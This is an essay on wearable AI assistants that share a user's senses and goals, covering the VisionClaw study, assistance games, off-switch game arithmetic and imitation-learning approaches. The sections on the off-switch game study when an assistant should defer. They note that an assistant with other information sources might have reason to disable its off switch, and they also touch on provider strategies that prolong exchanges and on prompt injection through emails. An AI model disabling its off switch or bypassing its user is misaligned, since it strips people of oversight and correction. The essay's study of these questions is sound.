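# Personal assistants that share a user's senses and goals: agency, oversight and privacy

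## What it means for an assistant to share a user's senses and goals

A personal assistant that shares its user's senses and goals is software that takes in much of what one person sees, hears and does, and is meant to serve that person's goals over weeks or years. Its observations may come from a camera in glasses, a microphone or a program that captures the screen. Researchers call a recording egocentric when it shows the world from the user's point of view, as video from camera glasses does. The idea of such an assistant is much older than the technology, with roots in wearable computing, the study of how people work with computers, and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with agents that learn from a reward signal. Developers can now combine the necessary parts because camera glasses are on general sale, AI models can follow live video and speech, and software agents can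 operate a person's email, calendar and web browser.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VisionClaw*, joined those parts in an open-source system of that name, which runs on Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses.

### From the glasses to the shopping cart

Suppose the wearer holds up a book and asks VisionClaw to check its Amazon rating and add it to the cart if the rating is above 4.5. The glasses' microphone picks up the request while the camera sends 24 frames a second to an app on the wearer's phone. The app keeps about one frame a second, compresses it, and streams the images and sound together to Gemini Live, Google's model for spoken conversation. The model processes the audio directly, without a transcript.

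Gemini Live can identify the book and talk about it, but it cannot shop. Its only tool for anything beyond talk is "execute", which it calls with a written description of the task. The phone app forwards that description to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program running on the wearer's own computer or on a rented server. OpenClaw opens a browser, finds the book, reads the rating and adds the book to the cart if the condition is met. The result returns by the same route, and the wearer hears a spoken confirmation. Because one component perceives and another acts, if the model misreads the title, the agent may carry out its task correctly and still buy the wrong book.

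Liu and colleagues tested the system on 12 people, each of whom did four tasks under three conditions. With VisionClaw they had both the glasses and the agent. In the agent-only condition they had OpenClaw on a phone, without a camera feed, and had to type or say everything it needed to know. In the glasses-only condition they could ask Gemini Live about what was in front of them, but had to finish each job by hand on a phone. These were the mean completion times, with the number of people (out of 12) who succeeded:

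| Task | VisionClaw | Agent only | Glasses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a note from a printed receipt | 102 s (7) | 128 s (12) | 149 s (12) |
| Draft an email to a paper's first author | 106 s (10) | 131 s (8) | 216 s (12) |
| Check a book's rating, add it to the cart | 93 s (12) | 101 s (11) | 89 s (11) |
| Control a smart light bulb | 41 s (12) | 32 s (12) | 86 s (12) |

Averaged over the four tasks, VisionClaw was 37 percent faster than the glasses alone and 13 percent faster than the agent alone. The evidence for the first difference is much stronger. VisionClaw was significantly faster than the glasses alone on the email and light bulb tasks. None of the four time differences between VisionClaw and the agent alone was significant, and the agent alone had the better average on the light bulb task. On the book task, the three conditions did not differ significantly in time, though participants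 found the task easier with VisionClaw than with the glasses alone. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add glasses to an agent, which is the step that matters for shared senses, though it gives good reason to add an agent to glasses.

Results were worst for the receipt, where five of the 12 participants ended up with a faulty note, mostly because the system misread small print. One participant remarked, "You will always have to double check." Participants also rated how much in control of the system they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. The mean was highest in the agent-only condition (5.67), followed by VisionClaw (5.08) and the glasses alone (4.67). Only the difference between the highest and lowest means was significant.

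Each of the 12 participants tried every condition and so served as their own comparison. This makes large effects, such as the halving of time in the email result, visible even in a small group. But the group is too small to estimate a success rate precisely. Seven successes in 12 attempts, for example, fit a true rate anywhere from about 32 to 81 percent (95 percent interval). The study could also easily miss a modest benefit from the camera. The participants, with a mean age of 28, were also already familiar with AI assistants.

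In the second study, four of the VisionClaw researchers used the system in their own lives in February and March 2026. They used it on an average of 13.8 days each and logged 555 spoken requests in 25.8 hours of use. That is about 28 minutes per person per active day, so their term "always-on" describes the system's capability more accurately than their use of it. Looking things up accounted for 30 percent of requests and shopping for 19 percent. The rest involved saving notes, messaging, recalling past events and controlling devices. Only 39 percent of requests used the camera. At first, the four mostly asked about weather, news and products. Later, as the agent's memory files grew, they asked for briefings that combined calendar, email and lab notes, or asked what they had eaten that week. Once, a user asked about a printed paper that had already moved out of view, and the system answered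 from an earlier frame.

They did not trust it with important emails or purchases, and without a screen they often could not tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed. One called the experience a "lottery". Their diary establishes that such uses occur and roughly where they fail, but four people who built the system, know its architecture and forgive its faults cannot show how often others would use it or whether it would do them any good.

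### Three properties that can come apart

A long-term assistant that "shares a user's senses and goals" has three properties. Shared observation means it receives roughly what the user perceives, as it happens. Pursuit of the user's goals means it chooses actions to benefit the user, rather than to benefit an advertiser or raise a score of its own. Persistence means it carries memory and unfinished work from one day to the next.

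A system can share a user's senses, work toward a user's goals, or persist over time without doing the other two. Steve Mann began sending pictures from a head-mounted camera to the Web in 1994, according to MIT Media Lab's *A brief history of wearable computing*. The camera shared Mann's view but had no goal. In the agent-only condition of the VisionClaw experiment, OpenClaw worked toward the participant's goal for a minute or two, and its only information about the book was what the participant had typed or said. The clearest case of persistence alone is the agent proposed in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), which needs no user and would run for a long time, learning continually from its own stream of sensor signals and trying to maximize its own reward.

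Some systems have only two of the three properties: observation, persistence and goals. In *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) describe Organizm, a prototype that one of them used for six months. It plans the user's days from written logs, project notes and a calendar, so it has goals and persistence, but it has no camera or microphone. Lifelogging cameras such as SenseCam, which took pictures through the day for the wearer to look back on, observed and kept a lasting record but did not pursue goals. VisionClaw in daily use had all three properties, though weakly, since it acted only when spoken to.

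Evidence about one property does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, the laboratory study is evidence about what a camera and an agent add to a two-minute errand, but it does not show what happens when the same system has been remembering and acting for a year.

### Older plans for a thinking partner

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which meant finding papers, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements so he could compare them. Drawing on this record, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. Licklider wrote that humans would set the goals "at least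 in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he thought the period of partnership might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

Licklider divided the work between person and computer, but Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), treated a trained person and their language, methods and equipment as a single system and asked how to improve the whole. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could copy any line already on the page. Besides saving typing, it would change how people write. They could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, and so manage more complicated arguments. A change in one small ability spreads through all the others. By this reasoning, an assistant that helps someone for years will change that person.

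Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions. Because this includes comprehension, an assistant that tells the user a book's rating augments the user in Engelbart's sense, whereas one that quietly buys the book takes over an errand. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) makes the same distinction between two research traditions, one in which people and machines work together and one in which machines take over intellectual tasks completely. VisionClaw does some of each, sometimes within one request.

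Starner, Mann and colleagues (1997) argued in *Augmented Reality Through Wearable Computing* that a computer worn on the body could adapt to its user's surroundings, and so help more consistently and continuously than one on a desk. Their example was the Remembrance Agent, software that Thad Starner first wrote in 1993. In *The wearable remembrance agent*, Rhodes (1997) described a version that ran all the time and used the wearer's physical context to show notes that might be relevant, without waiting for a request. This is called proactive assistance. Rhodes and Maes (2000) found that people with such software retrieved information faster, and also retrieved and used more of it, than they would have with an ordinary search engine.

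VisionClaw is purely reactive, so in this one respect the wearable of 1997 went further. Liu and colleagues name proactive help as the next step, such as an assistant that recognizes a grocery store and brings up the shopping list. Hardware is less of an obstacle than it was. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, list 12 models of AI glasses released between September 2023 and June 2026. They also note that proactive help can interrupt the wearer, expose sensitive context or act on a wrong guess about the wearer's intentions.

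The Alberta Plan also describes a thinking partner, in terms of reinforcement learning. The first 11 of its 12 steps are for building an agent that learns and plans for itself. In the last step, which Sutton and colleagues call intelligence amplification, that agent has to help a second agent, possibly a person, decide faster and better. In one version, an "exo-cerebellum", named after the part of the brain that times and adjusts movement, would mainly supply predictions, and the partner would decide how to use them. In the other, an "exo-cortex" would also plan and form policies, which are rules for choosing an action after each possible history of observations. The VisionClaw wearer's instruction about the book is in effect a very simple policy, which is to add the book to the cart only after seeing a rating above 4.5.

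A user who gets only forecasts still makes every choice, while an exo-cortex already has a rule for choosing, so somebody has to decide whose purposes that rule serves. Most work so far has been on systems that only make forecasts. *Creating an Exocerebellum*, Pilarski's talk on progress toward this step, drew on work with powered artificial arms. Learning programs in these arms can make tens of thousands of forecasts in real time about position, load, temperature and muscle signals. In one test, a participant with an amputation finished a block-moving task sooner and switched less often between the arm's functions when the arm used learned predictions. Designers still had to choose what the system should predict and how those predictions should reach the user.

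### Four grades of observation

An assistant's policy can contain any amount of general knowledge, but Talebirad and colleagues point out that whatever it knows about a particular user must come from its history of observations. The observation channel, the set of sources through which the assistant learns about the user, therefore limits how personal its help can be. Talebirad and colleagues describe four grades of channel along a scale, and one assistant may combine several.

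Manual reports are the most deliberate. The user writes or says the tasks, goals and reflections that matter. These reports capture stated intentions directly, but they take effort and leave gaps. Organizm's user, who was also one of its designers, wrote logs on only nine days in February 2026.

Behavioral traces come from calendars, messages, health data and screen activity. The user doesn't have to report this information, and it provides evidence of what they did, which may differ from what they planned. It may also reveal more than they meant to share.

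With continuous capture, through glasses, cameras and microphones that stay on, the assistant can take in situations that nobody would think to report. VisionClaw is an example, although it also relies heavily on email, calendar and notes. At this level of capture, the assistant also starts to record many people other than the user.

Neural signals would also give an assistant information about the user's thoughts. Talebirad and colleagues stress how limited the results are so far. Researchers have decoded attempted speech from a participant with paralysis, a small vocabulary of inner speech, and some of the meaning of speech that people heard or imagined. Open-ended access to thought remains a hypothetical limiting case.

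A higher grade gives the assistant more data, but not necessarily the data a task requires. A calendar can show that two meetings clash and still give almost no information about why the user keeps putting off the report due on Friday. A camera may not help much either, but the user might be able to explain the delay in one honest sentence.

### Who is involved, and what they disagree about

Besides the user and the assistant, two other parties are involved, the provider and bystanders. The provider is the company or project that trains, hosts or updates the assistant. VisionClaw has more than one provider because Google hosts the model that receives the pictures and sound, while the OpenClaw project maintains the agent. A bystander is anyone other than the user whom the sensors record. Liu and colleagues suspect that bystanders will react differently to a camera connected to an agent than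 to a camera alone, because the wearer's AI "might be identifying and searching me". This is plausible, but they did not study bystanders.

Suppose a user in a bookshop picks up a book and says nothing. Views differ on what the assistant should do. One is that it should treat the gesture as weak evidence of what the user wants, remain unsure, and ask or wait when a mistake would do more harm than a question. Another is that it should do what this user would have done, which it has learned from long observation. A third is that the user should decide what the assistant may observe and whether its action counted as a success, perhaps only weeks later. A fourth is that the assistant should mostly hold back. It can have the book's rating ready, but the user should be the one to start things and choose between them.

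The disagreement is partly about facts. One question is how well an assistant can work out what people want without being told. Researchers have begun to measure this, and good guesses would reduce the need to ask. Another is whether an assistant that has observed nearly everything the user has observed still has a reason to wait for the user's decision. A user who asked for one book can check the cart, but a user whose assistant has made thousands of small choices over a year can't check them that way. By then, the user may also have lost the habit of making such choices, or may want different things because of the help. Whichever view the designers adopt, the assistant also observes the other customers in the bookshop, who haven't been asked for their consent.

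## The view that the assistant should stay unsure of the user's goals and learn them

People are bad at stating what they want, and a machine that follows their instructions literally can do a lot of damage. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that anyone who gives a task to a machine they can't easily interrupt should first make sure its goal is the one they actually want. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A vacuum robot that earns a reward for every bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

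It is easy to make the same mistake with a personal assistant. A user who tells it to keep Friday afternoons free probably doesn't mean that it should decline a call from the hospital. The user could add an exception for hospitals, but will think of most exceptions only when they come up. An assistant that runs for years will encounter many of them.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the 2016 paper, has drawn a design from this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates the design as three principles. The assistant's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and its ultimate source of information about them is what the person does. In the bookshop, then, the assistant would consider it somewhat more likely that the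 user wants the book if they pick it up, and less likely if they put it back.

An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from someone's behavior what reward they seem to be pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using it alone. The first, which is easy to fix, is that if the machine adopts that reward as its own, a robot that watches its user in the morning will try to get coffee for itself. The second is harder to fix. The technique assumes that people do the task as if nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach. For example, someone who makes coffee quickly never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

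### The assistance game

Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and an assistant. Its parts are:

- a set of world states *s*, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible goals, of which one, *θ*, is the person's;
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and *θ*;
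- starting probabilities for the state and *θ*, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

*θ* is drawn at random, and only the person sees it. In every round both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in at least one best pair, the assistant needs to track only the current state and its probability for each possible goal *θ*. In this model, staying unsure means keeping those probabilities and revising them as the person acts.

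The players can teach and ask without being programmed to. In one example, the person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each, and the assistant then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple 1 − *θ*. If *θ* is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But an assistant that saw two staples would infer that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the assistant's. Best play is to make one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), although on immediate value alone that choice is best only at exactly 0.5.

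In simulations with 500 randomly drawn goals, a robot also served the person better after a demonstration designed to teach than after an expert one. The teacher was an algorithm that used information about how the robot learned, which a busy user usually doesn't have.

The same logic gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. A question takes a moment of the user's time, but the answer can improve everything the assistant does afterwards. An assistant with the same payoff as the user will therefore ask when the improvement is worth that time.

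### When waiting beats acting

Waiting for permission is easy to put into numbers because it is a yes-or-no question about one planned action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a second paper by the same four researchers, models an assistant that is considering an action and has three options. It can act without giving the user a chance to object. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the user to allow it or switch the assistant off. The user knows what the action is worth, while the assistant knows only how probable each possible value is.

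Suppose an assistant is considering an action that is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 on average. If the assistant waits for a user who judges perfectly, only the good action goes ahead, which yields 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. The assistant doesn't need built-in respect for the off switch, because the user's decision gives it useful information.

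If the user misjudges with probability *e*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, waiting yields 1.8(1 − *e*) − 1.6*e*, or 1.8 − 3.4*e*. This exceeds 0.2 when *e* is below about 0.47, so the assistant should wait even if the user's judgment is only slightly better than chance.

If the probability of a good action is 0.99, acting yields 2.93 and waiting yields 2.97 − 3.01*e*. Waiting is then better only if *e* is below about 0.013.

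| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting wins while the user errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 47% of the time |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.70 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 1.3% |

A single error rate is crude, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the paper's own model of an imperfect user, the chance of allowing an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a more erratic user. When *β* is 1, the user blocks the good action 4.7 percent of the time and allows the bad one 1.8 percent of the time. Waiting then yields 1.69 in the first row of the table, far more than acting, and 2.83 in the last row, less than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of user error, and finds that the assistant's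 choice depends on only five statistics.

### After years of watching

An assistant that has shared someone's senses for years will be in the last row for much of what it does. If it has seen the user buy the same coffee 200 times, then by the arithmetic above, a user who answers carelessly one time in 50 is too unreliable to consult. The assistant waited because it was unsure what the user wanted, and years of observation are meant to reduce that uncertainty.

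One can reply that this is how it should be. If the 0.99 is correct and the user errs 5 percent of the time, acting yields 2.93 and waiting 2.82, so the user is better off if the assistant doesn't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. The stakes also matter, so an assistant that buys the coffee without asking would still ask before selling the user's car. If the probability stays at 0.99 but the bad outcome is worth −400, acting has an expected value of −1.03, and waiting beats both acting and doing nothing as long as the user errs less than about 43 percent of the time.

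I think this reply is right about coffee, but it leaves out that a user may mind being bypassed even when the purchase was the right one. For the user who errs 5 percent of the time, waiting is again the better choice if we subtract more than 0.11 for acting without permission. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related argument, that agents who care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to be indifferent to whether they dodge orders that express those preferences. The assistant would still have to learn how much this user minds, and for many errands the user may not mind at all.

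Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter rule for the off switch. The assistant would first compare its options on whether they obey the user's shutdown instruction, and consider their value for the task only to break ties, so no amount of task value could outweigh an order to stop. This rule fixes one goal in advance instead of leaving the assistant to learn it. It also applies only to an order the user has already given, so the assistant would still use the calculations above to decide whether to consult the user beforehand.

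The original model is also limited for an assistant with a camera because it treats the user's decision as the only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an assistant with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself. A later section discusses what changes when the user and assistant each observe things that the other doesn't.

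### A test with more than 10^400 possible goals

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only on small grids with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a person and an assistant build a house in the video game Minecraft. Both see the building site, which measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person sees a transparent blueprint of the house. The blueprint could show any of more than 10^400 houses. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

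The assistant's neural network uses the history of moves to estimate the probability of each block type at each location (in effect, a guess at the blueprint), predict the person's next move, suggest a move of its own, and estimate the reward still to come. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then tries out possible continuations and picks a move. Separating the guess about the blueprint from the choice of move made a large difference. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had to learn both at once from a noisy reward and mostly learned to do nothing. With a simulated person, PPO's best variant built 7 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27 percent.

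Training also required a realistic simulated person. The team recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined imitation of their moves with planning. Assistants that had trained with near-perfect simulated builders did worst when paired with other simulated people, which is a warning against assuming a rational user. With the more realistic simulated person, the team compared the assistant with two trained in ways that resemble common methods for language models:

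| Assistant | Moves the person made | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's moves and makes them when confident | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In the final test, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varied order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were struck by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

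So an assistant can stay unsure among a vast number of goals, compute what to do, and help real people. But a Minecraft house is an unusually convenient goal. It doesn't change, the user can see all of it, and the game scores it block by block. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's starting expectations were roughly right. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chat assistants on people's ratings, because a single step left or right is hard to rate in isolation. They suggest training chat assistants by the new method, with a second language model judging whether a conversation completed a described task, but most of what a user wants over a year has no such description.

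### Settling the goal in one move

In Minecraft, the assistant learned the goal over many moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that under certain conditions one move is enough. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, and the robot initially gives A a probability of, say, 0.2.

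A "literal" robot interprets the person's move as if the person had chosen it without considering the robot. Placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for A and one of two equally sensible moves for B. If the person does this, the robot raises its probability of A from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is one third. It still considers B more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and also completes it. The person therefore has no move that leads to shape A. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial probability of A is below one third, however rational it takes the person to be.

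A "pragmatic" robot assumes that the person chose the move knowing that the robot would interpret it. Someone who wanted B could just as easily have put the block on top and left no doubt, so when the block is at the side, the robot becomes certain that the person wants A. It then completes A, whatever probability it first gave A.

The proof assumes that every goal has signaling moves that no other goal shares, and that these moves do not make the person do worse at the task. It also assumes that both players know the robot's starting probabilities. The robot becomes fully certain only in the limit where people make no errors, and the more strongly it favors the wrong shape, the more exact the person must be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the result by computing the two-shape example, without human participants.

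For a personal assistant, speech often comes close to meeting these conditions. "Buy it" takes almost no effort to say and is hard to confuse with another request. Someone who picks up a book, however, might want to buy it, want to remember it, or be waiting for a friend. Most of what camera glasses record isn't addressed to the assistant, and a pragmatic assistant could read messages into gestures that weren't meant to communicate anything. Earlier critics raised a version of this worry, that pragmatic robots depend too much on whether the person really intends to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such robots respond more to what the person does, even when the robots' model of the person is inaccurate. That answer is persuasive for instructions, but with a stray glance the problem is that the assistant responds too much.

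### Objections and replies

**The starting probabilities may be wrong.** Suppose the assistant gives an action a 0.99 chance of being good, the true chance is 0.6, and the user errs 10 percent of the time. The assistant calculates that waiting is worth 2.67 and acting 2.93, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0.2 and waiting would have been worth 1.46. Making the assistant as uncertain as possible does not solve this. In the off-switch model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the user gets the most value when the assistant's uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when there are more actions to choose from.

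Defenders can at least show that rough estimates of uncertainty are much better than none. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its single best guess never deferred, while three approximate ways of tracking uncertainty led to similar decisions, including many to defer. But such estimates don't help much if the assistant starts with the wrong assumptions about its user. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of an assistant learning how much butter its user likes in a risotto, and assumes that both sides know in advance the distribution from which the user's taste comes. No provider knows that distribution for everything a new user might care about.

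**People's goals change.** The assistance game defines *θ* as "static", so an assistant can be slow to notice when its user's goals change. Suppose it is learning whether the user prefers meat or vegetarian dinners, and expects each dinner to match the preference 90 percent of the time. After 100 meat dinners, it would take 100 vegetarian ones to bring it back to even odds. Designers can reduce this problem by having the assistant assume a small probability that the goal changes each day, so that recent dinners count for more. Benavoli and colleagues concede that how an assistant should keep updating over time remains an open question. The problem is worse if the assistant's own help changes what the user wants, which a later section discusses.

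**Questions take time.** In the table above, a perfect answer from the user is worth 1.60 when the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, but only 0.04 when it has a 0.99 chance. Even a small interruption cancels the second gain. Benavoli and colleagues prove that once messages carry a penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational user. They advise users who value supervising the assistant not to penalize it for asking. But interruptions do burden the user, and an assistant trained to ignore this would be a nuisance. A provider that charges by use may also encourage too many of them. Benavoli and colleagues analyze a strategy they call "corporate", which picks suggestions by how likely the user is to accept them instead of how much they would improve things. With a rational user whose tastes it knows, an assistant using this strategy may offer any option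 slightly better than the current one, and so prolong the exchange.

**Some choices have no right answer for the user.** Suppose one job offer scores 8 for money and 3 for time with family, and another scores 4 and 8. The first job wins if the user gives money a weight above 5/9, and the second wins if the weight is lower. Many people have no settled weight, so they may choose differently if made to choose on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that even a fully rational person who chooses this way looks error-prone to the assistant. If the assistant is also sure of its own estimate, it has no reason to wait for the user.

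The proposed remedy is to let the user say that the options can't be compared, and to have the assistant learn several scales of value instead of one. If the user is rational, no alternative is then strictly better than deferring to them. This result is weaker than the original theorem, in which deferring was the best option, because there may be no best option when the scales conflict.

The remedy is harder to apply when the assistant learns mostly by watching. If the user takes the first job, the assistant records the choice and perhaps a few sleepless nights before it. It would probably have to ask the user to learn that they never thought one job better than the other.

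## The view that the assistant should imitate the user

In an assistance game, the assistant tries to work out the user's goal. Another approach is to make the assistant resemble the user so closely that it has little left to work out. In the bookshop, this kind of assistant would buy the book if it predicted that this user, with this month's budget and a pile of unread novels at home, would have bought it.

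In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) makes the fullest case for an assistant that copies its user. People hired to act for someone else may have different interests from that person, which economists call the principal-agent problem. An estate agent on commission, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a better price. To reduce this problem, Gwern proposes a language model that emulates the user's personality, values and preferences as closely as possible. The user would decide which tasks are worth doing and delegate them to the model.

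The copy would also screen the user's messages. Gwern's great-aunt no longer trusts herself to recognize a scam, so she has her daughter vet her callers. Gwern expects to be in the same position within a few years as AI-written fraud improves.

### Training a model on one person

Gwern would start from a language model without a fixed chatbot personality. Companies train chatbots on the averaged ratings of many people, and Gwern thinks this is why they are so bad at imitating a particular person. Gwern would then train the model on the user's emails, chat logs and past sessions. The model predicts each next piece of text, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the user's actual words more probable.

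Commercial models normally stop learning before release, and information about a user is kept in notes or in the current conversation. Gwern's model would keep adjusting its weights as new text arrived, a technique called dynamic evaluation. This takes at least three times as much computation as ordinary use, because calculating an adjustment takes about twice as much as making a prediction. The model could also lose older abilities as it learned, so Gwern would mix in perhaps 5 percent general text. Models trained on a statement often fail to infer what follows from it, so the model would also write paraphrases of the user's text and commentary on it, and train on those.

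The copy would also ask the user questions, choosing those whose answers would reveal the most. One method is to run several slightly different versions of the model and ask about the points on which their predictions disagree. Gwern already uses a simpler method, in which a chatbot reads an essay, drafts many questions for its author, writes several possible answers to each, and then picks the most interesting question. The user would answer many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. Each answer or correction would go into the model's weights, so the user wouldn't have to give it twice.

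Finally, the model would serve only one person. A general chatbot takes instructions from anyone, which is why a stranger can hide commands in a web page or an email. A copy of the user would have no more reason to obey those commands than the user has. Gwern presents this as speculation. It is most plausible for requests that are out of character, such as sending all one's passwords to a stranger, and less plausible for ordinary ones, such as a forged message from the user's sister asking for a phone number.

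Gwern's first prototype, planned for summer 2026, would be a model of under 100 billion parameters trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own text, including more than a million chat messages. It would pass Gwern's test if Gwern could type a one-sentence idea and get back an essay fit to publish without heavy revision. Gwern finishes less than one good piece a month and hopes to finish one to three a day with the model. Gwern's essay gives no results yet, and Gwern labels its confidence level "possible".

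### What the imitation guarantees promise

Gwern expects errors to become rare quickly, citing theorems about imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from someone's demonstrations. The main theorem concerns DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced to solve a problem with plain copying.

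An assistant that simply copies a demonstrator learns only from situations the demonstrator got into. Its first mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. If it makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step in the demonstrator's situations, it can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps. With an error probability of 1 in 10,000, that is up to 100 mistakes in 1,000 steps, compared with an expected 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

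DAgger has the learner practice its own mistakes:

1. The demonstrator does the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner does the task itself, and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the last two steps repeat.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A program trained only to copy a human's laps kept falling off the track, however many it was given, because the laps were much alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

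The theorem limits how much worse the learner does than the demonstrator. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about *uTε*<sub>N</sub>, plus a constant. *ε*<sub>N</sub> is the lowest error rate this kind of model can achieve over the situations that came up in training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

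So the theorem guarantees performance close to the best the model can manage, which may not be good. Suppose the best available copy of a user still makes the wrong choice 2 percent of the time. With *u* equal to 1, the bound allows 20 wrong choices in 1,000, and more rounds of correction don't lower it. A comment in the source code of Gwern's page, attributed to the AI model Claude, acknowledges that such bounds don't guarantee a model that "writes like Gwern". Gwern is optimistic mainly because people may differ in fairly simple ways, which perhaps a few thousand bits of information could describe. If that is right, a large model could represent almost anyone, and *ε*<sub>N</sub> would be small.

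If one mistake can spoil everything that follows, *u* grows with *T*, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying. This matters less in the game, which puts a fallen kart back on the track, than for a personal assistant, whose mistakes can be irreversible, such as sending an angry email to an employer.

DAgger also needs the demonstrator to label every situation the learner reaches, which no user would do for a year. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a learner that asks the demonstrator less and less often, in a world that never restarts. It deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and asks with the remaining probability. If its estimates are 0.6 for buying the book, 0.2 for putting it back and 0.1 for photographing it, it asks 10 percent of the time. The main result is an upper limit on the probability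 of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. This gives some protection against an assistant emptying the savings account of a user who would almost never do so, but none against overspending if the user regularly overspends.

### Why ordinary days say little

A footnote on lifelogging in Gwern's essay raises a problem for an assistant that shares its user's senses. Gwern thinks lifelogs could get a copy of a person started and keep it up to date, but doubts that they are as important as people used to think. Most days are predictable, and people spend little time doing unusual things or examining what they care about. The racing game had the same problem, since more laps of the same kind taught the copier nothing new.

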